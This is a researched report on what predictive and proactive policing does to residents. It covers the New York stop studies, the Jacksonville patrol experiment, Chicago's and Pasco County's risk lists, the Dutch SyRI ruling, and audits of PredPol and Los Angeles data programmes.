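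Some students did benefit, as schools had about 8% fewer violent and disruptive incidents under police commanders whose officers made more stops. But students in schools with many Black students reported feeling less safe, according to Chalkbeat's *Stop-and-frisk under Michael Bloomberg led more black students to drop out* (2020).

### What happened when the stops ended?

A lawsuit over unconstitutional stops led New York to cut police stops by 95% from 2012. *Stopped by the Police* (Tebes and Fagan, 2022) compares schools whose students lived in heavily policed areas with schools whose students lived where stops had been less common. It estimates that the reduction in stops kept about 660 students a year from dropping out of high school, over 90% of them Black or Hispanic.

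Before the reform, police in higher-crime neighbourhoods made 7.5 stops a year for every Black boy aged 14 to 18 who lived there. Only one stop in 770 across the city turned up an illegal gun.

The paper is a preliminary draft. Its estimates of how much the yearly risk of leaving school fell range from 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points, depending on the method. The schools it compares may also have changed in other ways after 2012, although Tebes and Fagan checked for some of these changes, such as new rules on suspending students.

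Tebes and Fagan conclude that the officers' presence deterred serious crime and the stops did not. In the neighbourhoods where stops fell most, serious crime did not rise any more than in others over the next five years. In the impact zones, where both stops and officers had increased by about 35%, felonies and violent misdemeanours were down 8% by the third year.

Campbell (2025), in *What Does Federal Oversight Do to Policing and Public Safety?*, found that Seattle police made far fewer stops in minority neighbourhoods after a federal investigation began in 2011, with no detectable effect on public safety.

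### Health and later offending

Health studies usually compare people whom police have stopped with people whom they have not. Geller, Fagan and colleagues (2014), in *Aggressive Policing and the Mental Health of Young Urban Men*, surveyed New York men aged 18 to 26. Those who reported more police contact also reported more symptoms of trauma and anxiety, especially if the stops had been intrusive or seemed unfair. The sample was 1,261 men in 37 neighbourhoods, of whom 85% had been stopped at least once and 46% in the past year (Medical Xpress, *Stop and frisk linked with trauma and stress, sociology study finds*, 2014).

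The survey can't show whether the stops or the symptoms came first. An anxious man may remember a stop as more intrusive, or may look nervous and attract an officer's attention. Men who are stopped often may also live with more violence, which could cause the same symptoms.

Del Toro, Lloyd and colleagues (2019) surveyed 645 boys four times, six months apart, for *The criminogenic and psychological effects of police stops*. The boys, mostly Black or Latino, attended six high schools in heavily policed neighbourhoods of a southern American city. Those who reported being stopped reported more delinquency 6, 12 and 18 months later, even after the researchers adjusted for the delinquency they had reported earlier. The link between stops and later delinquency was stronger for boys who were younger at their first stop, and distress after the stop accounted for part of it.

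If stops cause later offending, a patrol could prevent a theft this week and contribute to another next year. But the study does not prove that stops have this effect, since a boy who starts spending time with a new group of friends may get stopped more and also steal more. The sample is also unusual, because the city chose the schools and the researchers had to leave out 637 boys who answered too few questions.

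*Police stops to reduce crime* (Petersen, Weisburd and colleagues, 2023) combined 40 studies of pedestrian stops. People the police had stopped had 46% higher odds of a mental health problem and 36% higher odds of a physical one. If 20 in 100 people would otherwise have a mental health problem, 46% higher odds would mean about 27 in 100. People who had been stopped also reported more delinquency and worse opinions of the police. Most of the 40 studies had weak designs, and many of the studies of individuals could not establish whether the stop came before the problem.

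A stop may affect the rest of the family too. In *The Relationship between Youth Police Stops and Depression among Fathers*, 24% of fathers whose children had been stopped were depressed, compared with 9% of other fathers. This unadjusted difference is almost certainly larger than the effect of the stops, because the fathers of stopped children were also poorer and more likely to have been in prison or to have had depression before.

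Together, the health studies make it likely that stops harm some of the people stopped, but they provide little evidence of how much. Their evidence about neighbours is even weaker, and the school studies are more informative on that question.

### Do more officers have to mean more minor arrests?

Arrests for minor offences depend heavily on what a department asks of its officers. They rose in the impact zones. Between 2015 and 2018 New York tried a different approach, neighbourhood policing, which gave officers a regular beat and set aside a third of their shift for talking to residents and solving local problems. It also appointed hundreds of specialists to do the same work. The city hired 1,300 more officers at about the same time, and many of them worked on the programme.

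*Effects of New York City's Neighborhood Policing Policy* (Beck, Antonelli and Piñeros, 2021) used earlier records from 76 precincts to predict how many arrests there would have been without the policy. In the month it began, the typical precinct made 12% fewer misdemeanour arrests than predicted, and 21% fewer arrests on officers' own initiative. The falls were largest in poorer precincts outside Manhattan. Crime and the racial disparity in arrests did not change, but complaints about police misconduct rose briefly.

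The estimates assume that earlier trends would have continued, which is risky in a city where policing was changing quickly. But precincts adopted the policy at different times, so a single city-wide event is unlikely to explain the result. Beck and colleagues had expected more contact with residents to lead to more arrests, but the results suggest that a city can put more officers in poor neighbourhoods and still arrest fewer residents.

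### Voting after a patrol surge in Jacksonville

The political scientists Lerman and Weaver argue that unwanted contact with police teaches people that government is at best cruel and unresponsive, and at worst something to avoid. Other studies have found that people vote less after traffic stops and minor arrests. Naftel (2025), in *Can Policing Increase Participation?*, points out that this research concentrates on people who had bad encounters with police, whereas most residents mainly see officers drive past.

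Naftel used an experiment in Jacksonville, Florida, to test the effect on whole neighbourhoods. In early 2009 the sheriff's office picked 83 hot spots of street violence, most of them in poor and predominantly Black areas, and randomly divided them into three groups. For 90 days, 21 hot spots got heavy patrols with no particular instructions about tactics. Another 22 got officers trained to solve problems, for example by persuading a landlord to improve the lighting, and to avoid arrests where possible. The other 40 got ordinary policing.

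Naftel matched the hot spots to the voting records of 10,234 people who had registered before the experiment.

| | Heavy patrols | Problem-solving patrols |
|---|---|---|
| Extra stops, citations and arrests per hot spot | 28 | 5 (may be chance) |
| Turnout, August 2010 primary | +2.5 points | +1.8 points |
| Turnout, April 2011 local election | +2.8 points | +3.3 points |

Turnout in these elections was only 22.5% and 29.7%, so the increases were large. They were clearest among Black voters and came almost entirely from the hot spots with the most crime. The estimates for the November 2010 general election were also positive but less certain.

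Anger at the police can also bring people out to vote. Naftel looked for signs of this and found no protests, no surge of young first-time voters and no swing against the sheriff, who was up for re-election in 2011. Residents were not unusually fond of the police. In a 2008 survey, 88% of Black people in Jacksonville said local police treated Black people less fairly than white people.

Naftel's explanation is that residents of violent streets felt reassured when police finally paid attention to them. One resident had complained to a local newspaper in 2006 that "it takes a kid to get shot to bring the police here". Crime fell only a little during the experiment, if at all, so reassurance is a more plausible cause than improved safety.

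Because police assigned the patrols at random, this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than anything from New York. But the study covers one city and measures only voting. Its estimates are also too imprecise to rule out a turnout gap of one or two percentage points between the two kinds of patrol, so it can't show that arrests made no difference. The people police stopped may not have been registered to vote, in which case the study would miss any harm to them.

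Research on trust mostly finds little change. Kochel and Weisburd surveyed residents during a randomised hot spots experiment in St. Louis County, Missouri. According to Naftel, people on streets with more patrols felt closer to their neighbours and became more willing to step in when they saw disorder. A 2018 review by the National Academies found little evidence that proactive policing either provokes a backlash or improves people's opinion of the police. According to Del Toro and colleagues, the same review criticised researchers for mostly ignoring long-term effects and young people, where the New York studies found harm.

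### Why do the results differ?

Jacksonville's heavy patrols added only 28 stops, citations and arrests per hot spot over three months, so many residents would have seen the cars without dealing with an officer. A Black teenager in one of New York's higher-crime neighbourhoods, by contrast, could expect several stops a year. The research in the two cities therefore measured the effects of different kinds of policing, and the results fit Tebes and Fagan's finding that police presence and police stops have separate effects.

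Residents may also notice the number of police more than what the police do. During an experiment in Lowell, Massachusetts, officers broke up groups of loiterers and frisked people frequently. In surveys afterwards, residents reported noticing more police but no change in how officers behaved.

How long the policing lasts also matters. The Jacksonville patrols lasted 90 days, while impact zones lasted about a year on average and some lasted more than seven. Legewie argues in later work that exposure to policing builds up over adolescence, so studies of single incidents or short surges will miss much of the harm. In *Policing and Educational Outcomes*, Legewie and Farley (2022) estimate that very heavy long-term policing lowers Black students' high school graduation rate by about 8 percentage points. But neighbourhoods with years of heavy policing differ from others in many ways, so it is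 harder to isolate the effect of ten years of policing than of one.

An average for a whole area can also hide harm to a few people. A review by Petersen and colleagues found that being stopped lowered people's opinion of the police by 0.38 standard deviations. If police stop 5% of residents and nobody else changes their mind, the average opinion in the area falls by 0.05 × 0.38 = 0.019 standard deviations, too little for an ordinary survey to detect. A tiny improvement among the other 95% would cancel it out. This may be why the review also found that stops had no effect on the attitudes of communities as a whole.

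The studies also looked at different people. Registered voters in the Jacksonville hot spots were 40 years old on average, and 62% were women. In New York, 93% of the people police stopped were male and more than half were under 25. The same patrol may make a grandmother feel safe enough to walk to the polling station and make her grandson avoid the route to school. Adding her gain to his loss would give a small net effect for the neighbourhood, even if both effects were large.

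### Would the same happen in a box?

A box on a forecaster's list usually gets much less policing than any of these places did. Suppose officers visit a box once on each of two daily shifts and stay for 20 minutes, the average in the Los Angeles trial. That comes to under five hours a week. The heavy patrols in Jacksonville averaged 53 hours a week in hot spots about twice the size of a box. Residents might not notice five hours of patrol a week, so they would be less likely to feel reassured or harassed.

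The effect on schooling would probably be smaller too. In the impact zones, stops rose by 33% and English scores for 13-year-old Black boys fell by 0.07 standard deviations. If a forecast raised stops in their neighbourhood by 3%, and the harm shrank in proportion, their scores would fall by less than 0.01 standard deviations. That would be too small to measure, though it could still add up over thousands of students. Nobody has shown that the harm shrinks in proportion, and the results on New York's commanders suggest it may not.

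How long a box stays on the list also matters. In the jurisdiction that Jabri studied, most boxes were listed only briefly, so a child living in one would be exposed to police for far less time than a child who spent a year in an impact zone. In Los Angeles's Southwest Division, however, the algorithm kept most of its boxes on the list for weeks, unlike the analyst. The software could therefore have exposed the same families to police for much longer than the analyst's map would have, even if total patrol time stayed the same.

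Children also move between boxes during the day. If the list includes several boxes between a boy's home and his school, he may meet police on the way most mornings, even if they spend little time in any one box. For him, the cluster could resemble a small impact zone.

The most important difference is what the officers do. Impact zone officers were new recruits under pressure to make stops, and a police department that gave its officers a list of boxes and put them under the same pressure could expect some of the same harm. A department that told them to park where people could see them would be closer to the Jacksonville experiment. Jabri found that the racial gap in traffic arrests widened in listed boxes, which is a reason to doubt that officers left to choose for themselves will always park and stay visible.

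Police practice varies so much that no single estimate will fit every city. Abrams and Goonetilleke (2025), in *Stop and Frisk Around the Country*, found that stop rates differed almost a hundredfold across 16 American cities between 2019 and 2023. A department's own figures may also be too low. In 2025, New York's court-appointed police monitor cited ISLG's *An Examination of NYPD Stop and Frisk Practices* (2025), which found that officers had filed no stop report for 23% of the people they stopped in encounters they themselves classed as stops.

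Researchers could study the boxes directly. Legewie and Fagan needed only the boundaries and dates of the impact zones and students' addresses and test scores. PredPol's lists record the place and time of every box, and millions of its predictions are already public. Researchers could match these to school records to see whether children's scores fell when their street was on the list. The comparison would be much more reliable if a random sample of high-risk boxes were kept off the list.

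## Does being marked as high-risk do harm of its own?

Officers who receive a forecast learn where to go and that their department considers the place or person dangerous. That label might do harm even if it brought no extra patrols. It could change what officers expect of the people they meet, what the law lets officers do, and how buyers, employers and other outsiders treat residents.

If police stops cause the harm, as the schooling and health research suggests, a police force can reduce it by making fewer stops. If the high-risk label itself causes harm, the force also has to limit who sees the list and how long a name stays on it.

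### The first Chicago list

In March 2013 the Chicago police gave their district commanders the first Strategic Subject List, of 426 names. The score used arrest records to estimate a person's risk of being murdered. It was based on how many people arrested with them had later been murdered, and how many people arrested with those people had been. A man who had never hurt anyone could rank near the top because people arrested with him had later been murdered.

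Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated this version for RAND. The people on the list were in danger. Within a year, 0.7% of them died by homicide, compared with 0.003% of residents with no criminal record. But that was only 3 of the city's 405 homicide victims that year, so more than 99% of the victims were not on the list.

Commanders got almost no guidance on what to do with the names. In 7 of the 22 districts, officers went looking for the people on the list, usually at home. In 10 others, officers made contact if they happened to notice someone on the list, and the remaining 5 did some of both. Only one district commander's visits included somebody from a non-profit that could arrange services.

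Some people stayed off the list despite having scores similar to those on it, because each district got about 20 names however risky its residents were, and headquarters staff changed some of the choices. The police would not choose names at random, so Saunders and colleagues weighted the people left off to make them closely resemble, as a group, those on the list in age, race, past arrests and past contact with police. The table compares the two groups over the following year. A ratio of 2 means the outcome was roughly twice as likely for people on the list.

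| Outcome | Ratio, listed to unlisted | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Murder victim | 1.04 | No |
| Shooting victim | 0.80 | No |
| Arrest for murder | 1.57 | No |
| Arrest for a shooting | 2.88 | Yes |
| Any arrest | 1.22 | No |
| Contact card (an officer's record of an encounter) | 1.48 | Yes |

The list brought people more police contact but no detectable protection. The result for shooting arrests is striking, but it is based on only 9 people from the list and 5 from the matched group, and the plausible range is about 1.2 to 6.7. The researchers also tested five outcomes related to gun violence and only this one stood out, so the result could be due to chance.

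### Did detectives use the list to find suspects?

If arrests for shootings did rise, the extra police contact might explain it, since an officer who keeps questioning the same man may eventually learn something that links him to a shooting. Saunders and colleagues tested this and found that people with more police contact were hardly any more likely to be arrested for a shooting. Almost all of the difference between the two groups remained after adjusting for contact.

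The Chicago police offered another explanation, which was that they looked through the list for possible suspects after a shooting. If so, two men could have had the same number of encounters with officers, but detectives would have noticed only the one on the list. This is the closest thing to evidence that a risk label has an effect separate from that of patrols.

This evidence is still weak. Headquarters staff used their own intelligence to choose the names, so they may have picked people they already suspected of shootings, and those suspicions would not appear in the data. Even after the weighting, the average risk score was 269 for people on the list and 209 for the others, and the researchers had to adjust for the remaining gap statistically.

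It is also unclear whether the extra arrests did harm, because the study doesn't report how many led to convictions. The gunmen's neighbours benefited if the list helped police catch gunmen who would otherwise have escaped, but the harm was serious if detectives arrested innocent men because their names were on the list.

### What officers thought a score meant

By 2018 almost 400,000 people had a score, because the police had begun scoring everyone they had arrested in the previous four years. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) points out that, as a result, somebody arrested once for a non-violent misdemeanour could have a score, while a gunshot victim with no arrests could not.

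Some officers assumed that a high-risk score meant gang involvement. One district commander estimated that about 95% of people with scores were gang members or associates, and an intelligence officer said that all of them were. The department's own data listed 16.3% as confirmed gang members. These two remarks show that officers can mistake a score for a sign of gang membership, but not how common the mistake was. The inspectors did not measure whether such beliefs changed how officers behaved.

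Every member of the department could look up the scores, and from March 2015 officers wrote them into arrest reports. Prosecutors, the county sheriff and the mayor's office also received some of them, although senior police staff told the inspectors that no outside agency had access. Nobody updated the scores from August 2016 to January 2019, so a man who had stayed out of trouble for two years still had his old one.

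For some people the label could have legal consequences. A high score could help trigger a "custom notification", in which police warned a person about his risk and put him in touch with social services. According to the department's rules, prosecutors might then charge him more harshly after any later arrest, even if none of his earlier arrests had led to a conviction. The label was not always a burden, though, because the sheriff also used the scores to offer people in custody voluntary classes in anger management and conflict resolution.

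The police shut the programme down on 1 November 2019, a month after its federal funding ended. They had never obtained the algorithm from the university that built it. The custom notifications continued, with the same rules on charging. The Chicago Office of Inspector General advised the department to delete the old scores and stop other agencies from seeing them. Otherwise, people could have stayed marked as high-risk after the programme ended.

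### Home visits in Pasco County

In Pasco County, Florida, near Tampa, the sheriff's office told deputies to keep visiting the people on its list. *Targeted*, a 2020 investigation by the Tampa Bay Times, identified 946 people the office had targeted since 2015, at least a tenth of them under 18. Deputies had made more than 12,500 visits.

Every three months a computer scored people on their criminal records. They got points for being a suspect and for each arrest, even if prosecutors dropped the charges. Appearing in five or more police reports also raised the score, even if the person was the victim or a witness. Analysts then used the scores and their own judgement to choose about 100 names for the list.

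A 15-year-old boy was on the list after a single arrest, for stealing motorised bicycles with a friend. Deputies went to his home at least 21 times in about five months. The sheriff's office said he belonged to a criminal network, but he denied being in a gang.

The label also led deputies to enforce laws that they would probably have ignored at a neighbour's home. A former corporal said that if a family would not answer questions, his team looked for violations such as missing house numbers, and even measured the grass. One mother was fined $2,500 for keeping five chickens in her back garden. A deputy told another mother, on camera, that his orders were to enforce "every single violation" at homes where people were committing crimes.

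The second mother was not on the list, but her teenage son was. Deputies first arrested her in 2016, on the day she refused to discuss him without a lawyer and drove off. They arrested her again two years later, when her screen door hit a deputy in the chest. Because she was on probation, she could not get bail, and she spent 76 days in jail before accepting a plea deal. She now has a felony conviction and told the newspaper she had been unable to find work since.

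Most of the 21 families who described the visits found them unhelpful or unbearable. Of the parents the Tampa Bay Times interviewed, two were having trouble with their teenagers and appreciated the deputies' help, and a third did not mind the visits.

The sheriff's office defended the programme by citing a 36% fall in property crime between 2011 and 2019, in a statement published in the Tampa Bay Times' *Read the Pasco Sheriff's Office response to our investigation*. But the newspaper found similar falls in the seven largest neighbouring jurisdictions. Violent crime per resident rose by 8% in Pasco, or 4% by the sheriff's figures, while it fell by at least 14% in each of the others. The sheriff's office replied that its neighbours also used "intelligence-led policing", though four of them told the newspaper they did not use algorithms to pick out offenders. These comparisons can't show what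 would have happened in Pasco without the list, but they give little reason to credit it with the fall in property crime.

The office also said that it based its scores only on criminal history, not race. The newspaper found no sign that the programme disproportionately targeted any racial group in the county, which is overwhelmingly white. The Pasco case therefore shows that a risk list can do harm without being racially biased.

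### How the Pasco lawsuit ended

Four residents sued the sheriff in 2021. In 2022 the judge dismissed their claim of unequal treatment. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Taylor v. Nocco*, he ruled that people on the list were not a group the Constitution specially protects. Their other claims survived, and the two sides settled in December 2024, just before trial.

*Case Closed* (Wilson, 2024) describes internal documents that the residents' lawyers obtained. In one email, a deputy wrote that the goal was to get people "to move away or go to prison". Another deputy listed helping to get people evicted from 13 addresses as his main achievement of the year. If being labelled high-risk leads to a family losing its home, the label does much more harm than the police visits alone.

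Wilson works for the Institute for Justice, which represented the residents, and writes that the sheriff admitted violating the Constitution. The *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024) states more cautiously that some visits went beyond what the law allows an ordinary caller at the door and interfered with family relationships and personal liberty. The residents received $105,000, and the sheriff promised not to bring back the list or anything much like it, but he denied liability. The court had already found that the written policies were not unconstitutional on their face, and it never decided whether deputies had applied them unconstitutionally to these four people.

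### What does a "high-crime area" allow?

Marking a place as high-risk can make it easier for police to stop people there lawfully. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), the United States Supreme Court upheld, by five votes to four, the stop of a man who ran when police cars arrived in a part of Chicago known for drug dealing. Officers had caught him, patted him down and found a loaded handgun. Being in a high-crime area does not on its own create the reasonable suspicion needed for a stop, but officers can count it alongside what a person does, such as running away unprovoked. Running from police could therefore justify a stop in a high-crime area when it might not elsewhere.

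The Court did not define a high-crime area. Grunwald and Fagan, in *The End of Intuition-Based High-Crime Areas* (2019), examined more than two million stops in New York and found that officers had applied the term to almost every block in the city, with hardly any relation to crime rates.

Andrew Ferguson, the law professor who spoke at the National Academies workshop, has argued that crime data could make the term "high-crime area" much more precise. A judge could ask whether a particular block had an unusual risk of a particular crime at the time of a stop. A burglary forecast would then not help justify a drug search, and a street would not count as high-crime just because it was near one that did. But Ferguson also expected courts to accept forecasts as one ground for suspicion, which could make stops easier to justify in any area the software marks as high-risk.

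Even an accurate forecast is very weak evidence about any one person. The expected number of crimes in Box A was 0.0223 for the day. If 200 people pass through and no crime has more than one culprit, about one passer-by in 9,000 will commit one of the forecast crimes.

Running from police may also be weaker evidence of wrongdoing in a high-crime area than elsewhere. Justice Stevens, who disagreed with the majority in *Wardlow*, pointed out that innocent people may run because they fear the police. The example below uses invented numbers and assumes that half of all people carrying illegal guns run when they see an officer.

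| | Ordinary street | High-crime area |
|---|---|---|
| People passing | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Carrying an illegal gun | 10 | 40 |
| Armed people who run | 5 | 20 |
| Unarmed people who run | 10 | 100 |
| Share of runners who are armed | 33% | 17% |

Guns are four times as common in the high-crime area, but a person who runs there is half as likely to have one as a person who runs in the other area, because many more unarmed people run there. If unarmed people ran equally rarely in both places, 67% of those who ran in the high-crime area would have a gun, and the majority's reasoning would hold. How strongly running suggests a gun depends on how people have learned to react to police, which a crime forecast does not measure.

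### Welfare fraud in Dutch "problem districts"

Governments can also mark a neighbourhood by choosing whose records to search. The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to look for benefit and tax fraud. It combined records from different agencies, gave points for signs of possible fraud and flagged people whose total passed a threshold. After a human check, officials could file a "risk report", which meant the person was worth investigating. The report could stay in a register for two years without the person's knowledge, and police and prosecutors could ask for it.

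The government confirmed in court that it had used SyRI only in "problem districts". Campaign groups argued that this harmed everyone living there. If officials search only districts with a bad reputation, they will find more fraud there than in districts they don't search, which seems to confirm the reputation. Even residents without a risk report would then suffer from the stereotype. The process they described resembles the feedback loop in drug arrests, with a district's reputation in place of its crime records.

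In February 2020 The Hague District Court struck down the rules behind SyRI (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). It held that they violated the right to respect for private life, because outsiders could not check how SyRI chose people and the safeguards were too weak. It also held that a risk report significantly affects a person's private life even if no investigation or penalty follows, though the court had no measurements of this effect.

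People often describe the ruling as a finding that SyRI discriminated against the poor. The court said only that there was a risk of links based on bias, for example against people with low incomes or an immigrant background, and that the government's secrecy made it impossible to tell whether the safeguards dealt with that risk. It also left several other matters open or decided them in the government's favour:

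- Using SyRI only in problem districts was not necessarily disproportionate.
- Fighting fraud was a good enough reason for some intrusion into private life, and risk profiles were not unlawful in themselves.
- The court did not decide whether SyRI broke European data protection law, including its limits on automated decisions.
- It did not order the government to publish the risk models or destroy the data.

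### How outsiders treat a bad address

The best evidence of neighbourhood stigma comes from *Effect of neighborhood stigma on economic transactions* (2015), for which Besbris, Faber and colleagues advertised used iPhones online and randomly varied the neighbourhood where the seller seemed to live. Advertisements from disadvantaged neighbourhoods got fewer replies. Some buyers may have distrusted the seller and others may just not have wanted to go there, but either way the seller lost potential customers because of the address.

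In a later experiment, researchers instead posed as buyers, answering advertisements for used phones and varying the buyer's apparent race or ethnicity and neighbourhood. Sellers favoured buyers from affluent areas, according to Rice University's *Sellers on classified ad websites favor buyers from affluent neighborhoods* (2019). Because the researchers assigned the addresses at random, these experiments are good evidence that a neighbourhood's reputation affects how strangers treat its residents. But those reputations had built up over many years, and nobody tested whether a police label would make them worse.

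Research on gang injunctions comes closer to testing the effect of an official label. These court orders bar alleged gang members from activities such as gathering in public within a mapped zone. The economist Emily Owens and colleagues found that in Southern California, house prices fell even though crime fell too. Less crime would normally raise prices, so buyers seem to have disliked something about the zones. It might have been the label, the heavier policing or the loss of freedom, and prices alone can't show which. Lower prices hurt owners, but tenants, who are often poorer, could gain if rents fell as well.

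Unlike injunctions, most crime forecasts are not public. A house buyer or employer in Los Angeles had no way of knowing which blocks were on the police's maps. A secret forecast probably creates little public stigma, unless neighbours notice the patrol cars and guess why they are there. But secrecy also makes a high-risk label harder to challenge. In Pasco County, the manuals included no way for residents to find out whether they were on the list or to appeal.

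### Separating the label from the patrol

No study has isolated the effect of an algorithmic label. Officers in the Los Angeles trial could not tell the algorithm's maps from the analysts', so any effect of the label would have been the same for both and would not have shown up in the comparison. Jabri compared boxes that were delivered to officers with boxes that were not. The delivered boxes came with both the label and an instruction to patrol, so either could have caused the wider racial gap in traffic arrests.

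A police force could test whether the label itself changes how officers behave. It would send officers to the same streets for the same number of minutes, but tell only a random half of the officers that a forecast had picked the street. If those officers stopped and searched more people than the others did, the label would be the reason. To test the Chicago police's explanation for the shooting arrests, a force could hide a random half of the names on the list from detectives while still offering everyone on it the same services.

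## What have audits of systems in use measured, and what have they missed?

Few police forces will let researchers randomly choose which map officers get, so most evidence about everyday use comes from audits. Inspectors, journalists or campaigners carry these out afterwards, using whatever records they can obtain.

Several things have to happen between a forecast and its effects on a resident, and most audits measure only one or two of them.

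| Link | What an auditor can count | In Box A |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | How often each block is on the list, and who lives there | The box is on the list for most of a month |
| Patrols | Minutes police spend there | An officer stays for 20 minutes |
| Contact | Stops, searches, citations and arrests | She stops the car with the broken brake light |
| Consequences | Debt, lost work, crimes prevented | The driver can't pay his fine, and a thief leaves the van alone |
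| Work left undone | How long other callers wait | Someone across the district waits longer for help |

Data on where forecasts fall can't show where officers go or whom they search. If officers never go to the poor blocks where most forecasts fall, the forecasts do little harm. But even forecasts spread evenly across a city can do a lot of harm if officers search people only on the poor blocks.

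### Where PredPol's forecasts fell

For the largest audit of forecasts, The Markup and the technology site Gizmodo downloaded 7.8 million predictions that PredPol had made for 70 clients. PredPol had left the data in cloud storage without a password, and a page on the Los Angeles police website linked to it. The two outlets kept only the 38 American police and sheriff's departments that had at least six months of predictions.

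The reporters counted the predictions in each census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people. They compared the 5% of block groups that had the most predictions to the whole jurisdiction.

| Group | Jurisdictions (of 38) where the most-targeted areas had more than their share of the group | Median correlation with number of predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Households under $45,000 a year | 27 | 0.27 |
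| Households over $200,000 a year | 8 | −0.21 |
| Black residents | 25 | 0.16 |
| Latino residents | 21 | 0.14 |
| White residents | 8 | −0.26 |

Predictions correlated more strongly with the share of poor households than with the share of Black or Latino residents, though much of the argument that followed was about race. All of these correlations are weak, which means that many poor areas had few predictions.

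A block group is also far bigger than a box. In Farmers Branch, Texas, many predictions fell on shopping centre car parks, and the analysis attributed them to the well-off residents nearby. The reporters checked single blocks where they could, in 135 block groups whose populations had barely changed since the 2010 census. In about two-thirds of these, the block with the most predictions had a larger share of Black or Latino residents than the typical block around it, so the main analysis may understate the racial gap. The reporters could not run a similar check for poverty because the 2010 census did not publish incomes for single blocks.

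Public housing often had the most predictions. At one complex in the small town of Jacksonville, Texas, PredPol forecast 3,276 assaults in 614 days, more than five a day. Police made 31 arrests there in that time. Four were for assault or domestic violence, and most of the others were for drug possession or outstanding warrants. The company said the town had set up too many shifts, which produced repeat predictions.

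### Did the predictions lead to arrests?

The reporters sent more than 100 requests for police records, and 11 departments supplied usable arrest data. In all 11, the areas with the most predictions had more arrests per resident than the jurisdiction as a whole. In Salisbury, Maryland, the rate was nearly seven times as high.

However, police made arrests in these places at the same rate whether or not PredPol had predicted a crime that day. One explanation is that officers were already busy there and mostly ignored the software. Plainfield's records show officers responding to fewer than 2% of predictions, though the records may be incomplete. Police in West Springfield, Massachusetts, said they never showed the predictions to individual officers. An audit of the forecasts there could find a large disparity even though police did not use them to send officers anywhere.

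The arrest data do not rule out harm from the software either. If a block is on the software's list almost every day, there are few days off the list to compare with, and the comparison would miss any gradual change in how officers treat the area. Most stops also end without an arrest, so arrest data do not include them.

### Were the forecasts just following crime?

The journalist Jesse Singal objected in *Liberal Condescension And Statistical Dishonesty Won't Help Crime Victims* that an accurate system would produce unequal forecasts if crime is unevenly distributed. The Markup and Gizmodo had not tested whether PredPol's predictions were accurate, so they could not rule out this explanation.

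In response to the suggestion that uneven reporting might distort the forecasts, Singal replied that the differences in reporting were much smaller than the differences in crime. Between 2006 and 2010, Black victims reported 54% of violent crimes to the police and white victims reported 46%. In 2008, Black people were about 2.2 times as likely as white people to be victims of a completed violent crime. Together, these figures mean that police records would show a ratio of about 2.6 instead of 2.2, so the records exaggerate the gap, but most of it is real.

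The same is probably true of income. According to the original article, people earning $50,000 or more reported crimes 12% less often than people earning $25,000 or less. If both groups suffered crime at the same rate, that difference would make the poorer group's crime rate look about 14% higher than the richer group's.

In 2018, a team led by a founder of PredPol estimated that the company's algorithm would expose Latino residents of Indianapolis to two to four times as much patrolling as white residents. The team found a way to narrow the gap, but it made the forecasts somewhat less accurate. PredPol did not adopt the change, and its chief executive argued that doing so would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods where people were most often victims of crime.

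Singal's objection is good, but his figures are national averages for violent crime, and many of the 38 departments were forecasting car theft and burglary. The objection also does not apply to crimes that police discover themselves, such as drug possession. PredPol made nearly 9,600 drug-related predictions for Piscataway, New Jersey, although the company says it tells clients not to forecast such crimes.

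To settle the question for a particular town, researchers would need to ask residents how often they had been victims of crime. Such a survey might find, for example, that the poorest areas suffer 30% of the town's burglaries.

- If 30% of burglary predictions fall there, the forecasts are following crime, as Singal suspects.
- If 50% fall there, uneven reporting or past patrols may be adding predictions.
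- If 15% fall there, the poorest areas are getting less protection than their crime rate would justify.

In *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021) found that the last result is a real possibility in parts of Bogotá. They had figures on victims for each district, but the American national crime survey samples too few people to provide such figures for a block group.

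The Markup's later test of Plainfield counted how often predictions came true. That doesn't show whether they were spread in proportion to crime, because they could be even if less than 1% came true in every neighbourhood. Even if Singal is right about the forecasts, an auditor would need to find out what officers did when they reached the predicted locations.

### How long did police stay in the boxes?

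In 2018 the civilian commission that oversees the Los Angeles police asked its inspector general to examine the department's data programmes. The inspector general's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) includes a month of location data from patrol cars. In January 2019, officers made 24,247 visits to 1,359 PredPol boxes.

| Length of visit | Share of visits |
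|---|---|
| 30 seconds or less | 56% |
| 31 seconds to 1 minute | 17% |
| 1 to 5 minutes | 18% |
| 5 to 10 minutes | 3% |
| More than 10 minutes | 5% |

The average visit lasted about three minutes, compared with 20 in the 2011–2013 trial. Two-thirds of the boxes got ten visits or fewer all month. The inspectors concluded that most visits were probably officers driving past, with little effect on residents. This makes it less likely that the patrols did much harm, but also less likely that they prevented much crime.

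The average may not reflect the visits that matter most. About 1,300 visits lasted more than ten minutes, which is long enough for a stop and search. The inspectors could not link visits to what officers did during them, and their count leaves out any boxes that PredPol selected but nobody visited.

The records were poor. The box with the most visits, 458, contained a police building. Officers' own logs sometimes differed greatly from the software's automatic measurements. For Devonshire in 2018, the logs showed 3,877 hours in the boxes, while the software recorded 901. For Harbor, the logs showed 9 hours and the software recorded 373. The department reported that time in the boxes rose by 41% that year while vehicle crime fell by 3%, but because the records were so poor, these two figures are weak evidence of whether the patrols worked.

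### The people on Los Angeles's list

The same review covered Operation LASER, which flagged both places and people. Officers gave a person five points for each of several factors, including gang membership, being on parole or probation, and a past arrest with a handgun. They added one point for every "quality police contact" in the past two years, which the department described as an encounter connected to an incident with a gun. Being questioned could therefore raise a person's score, which could lead to more questioning.

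By August 2018 the database included 637 people, 112 of whom had no points. Some police divisions had simply taken names from detectives or patrol officers. Among the people with a detailed score, 44% had at most one recent arrest for violence. One division instructed officers in its bulletins to stop the person or "develop reasonable suspicion to do so".

Most people on the list seem to have had little contact with police because of it. Almost 30% had no recorded activity, and officers who went looking for someone failed to find them about 70% of the time. But the records also included many stops and arrests, and the inspectors usually could not tell whether the programme had caused them.

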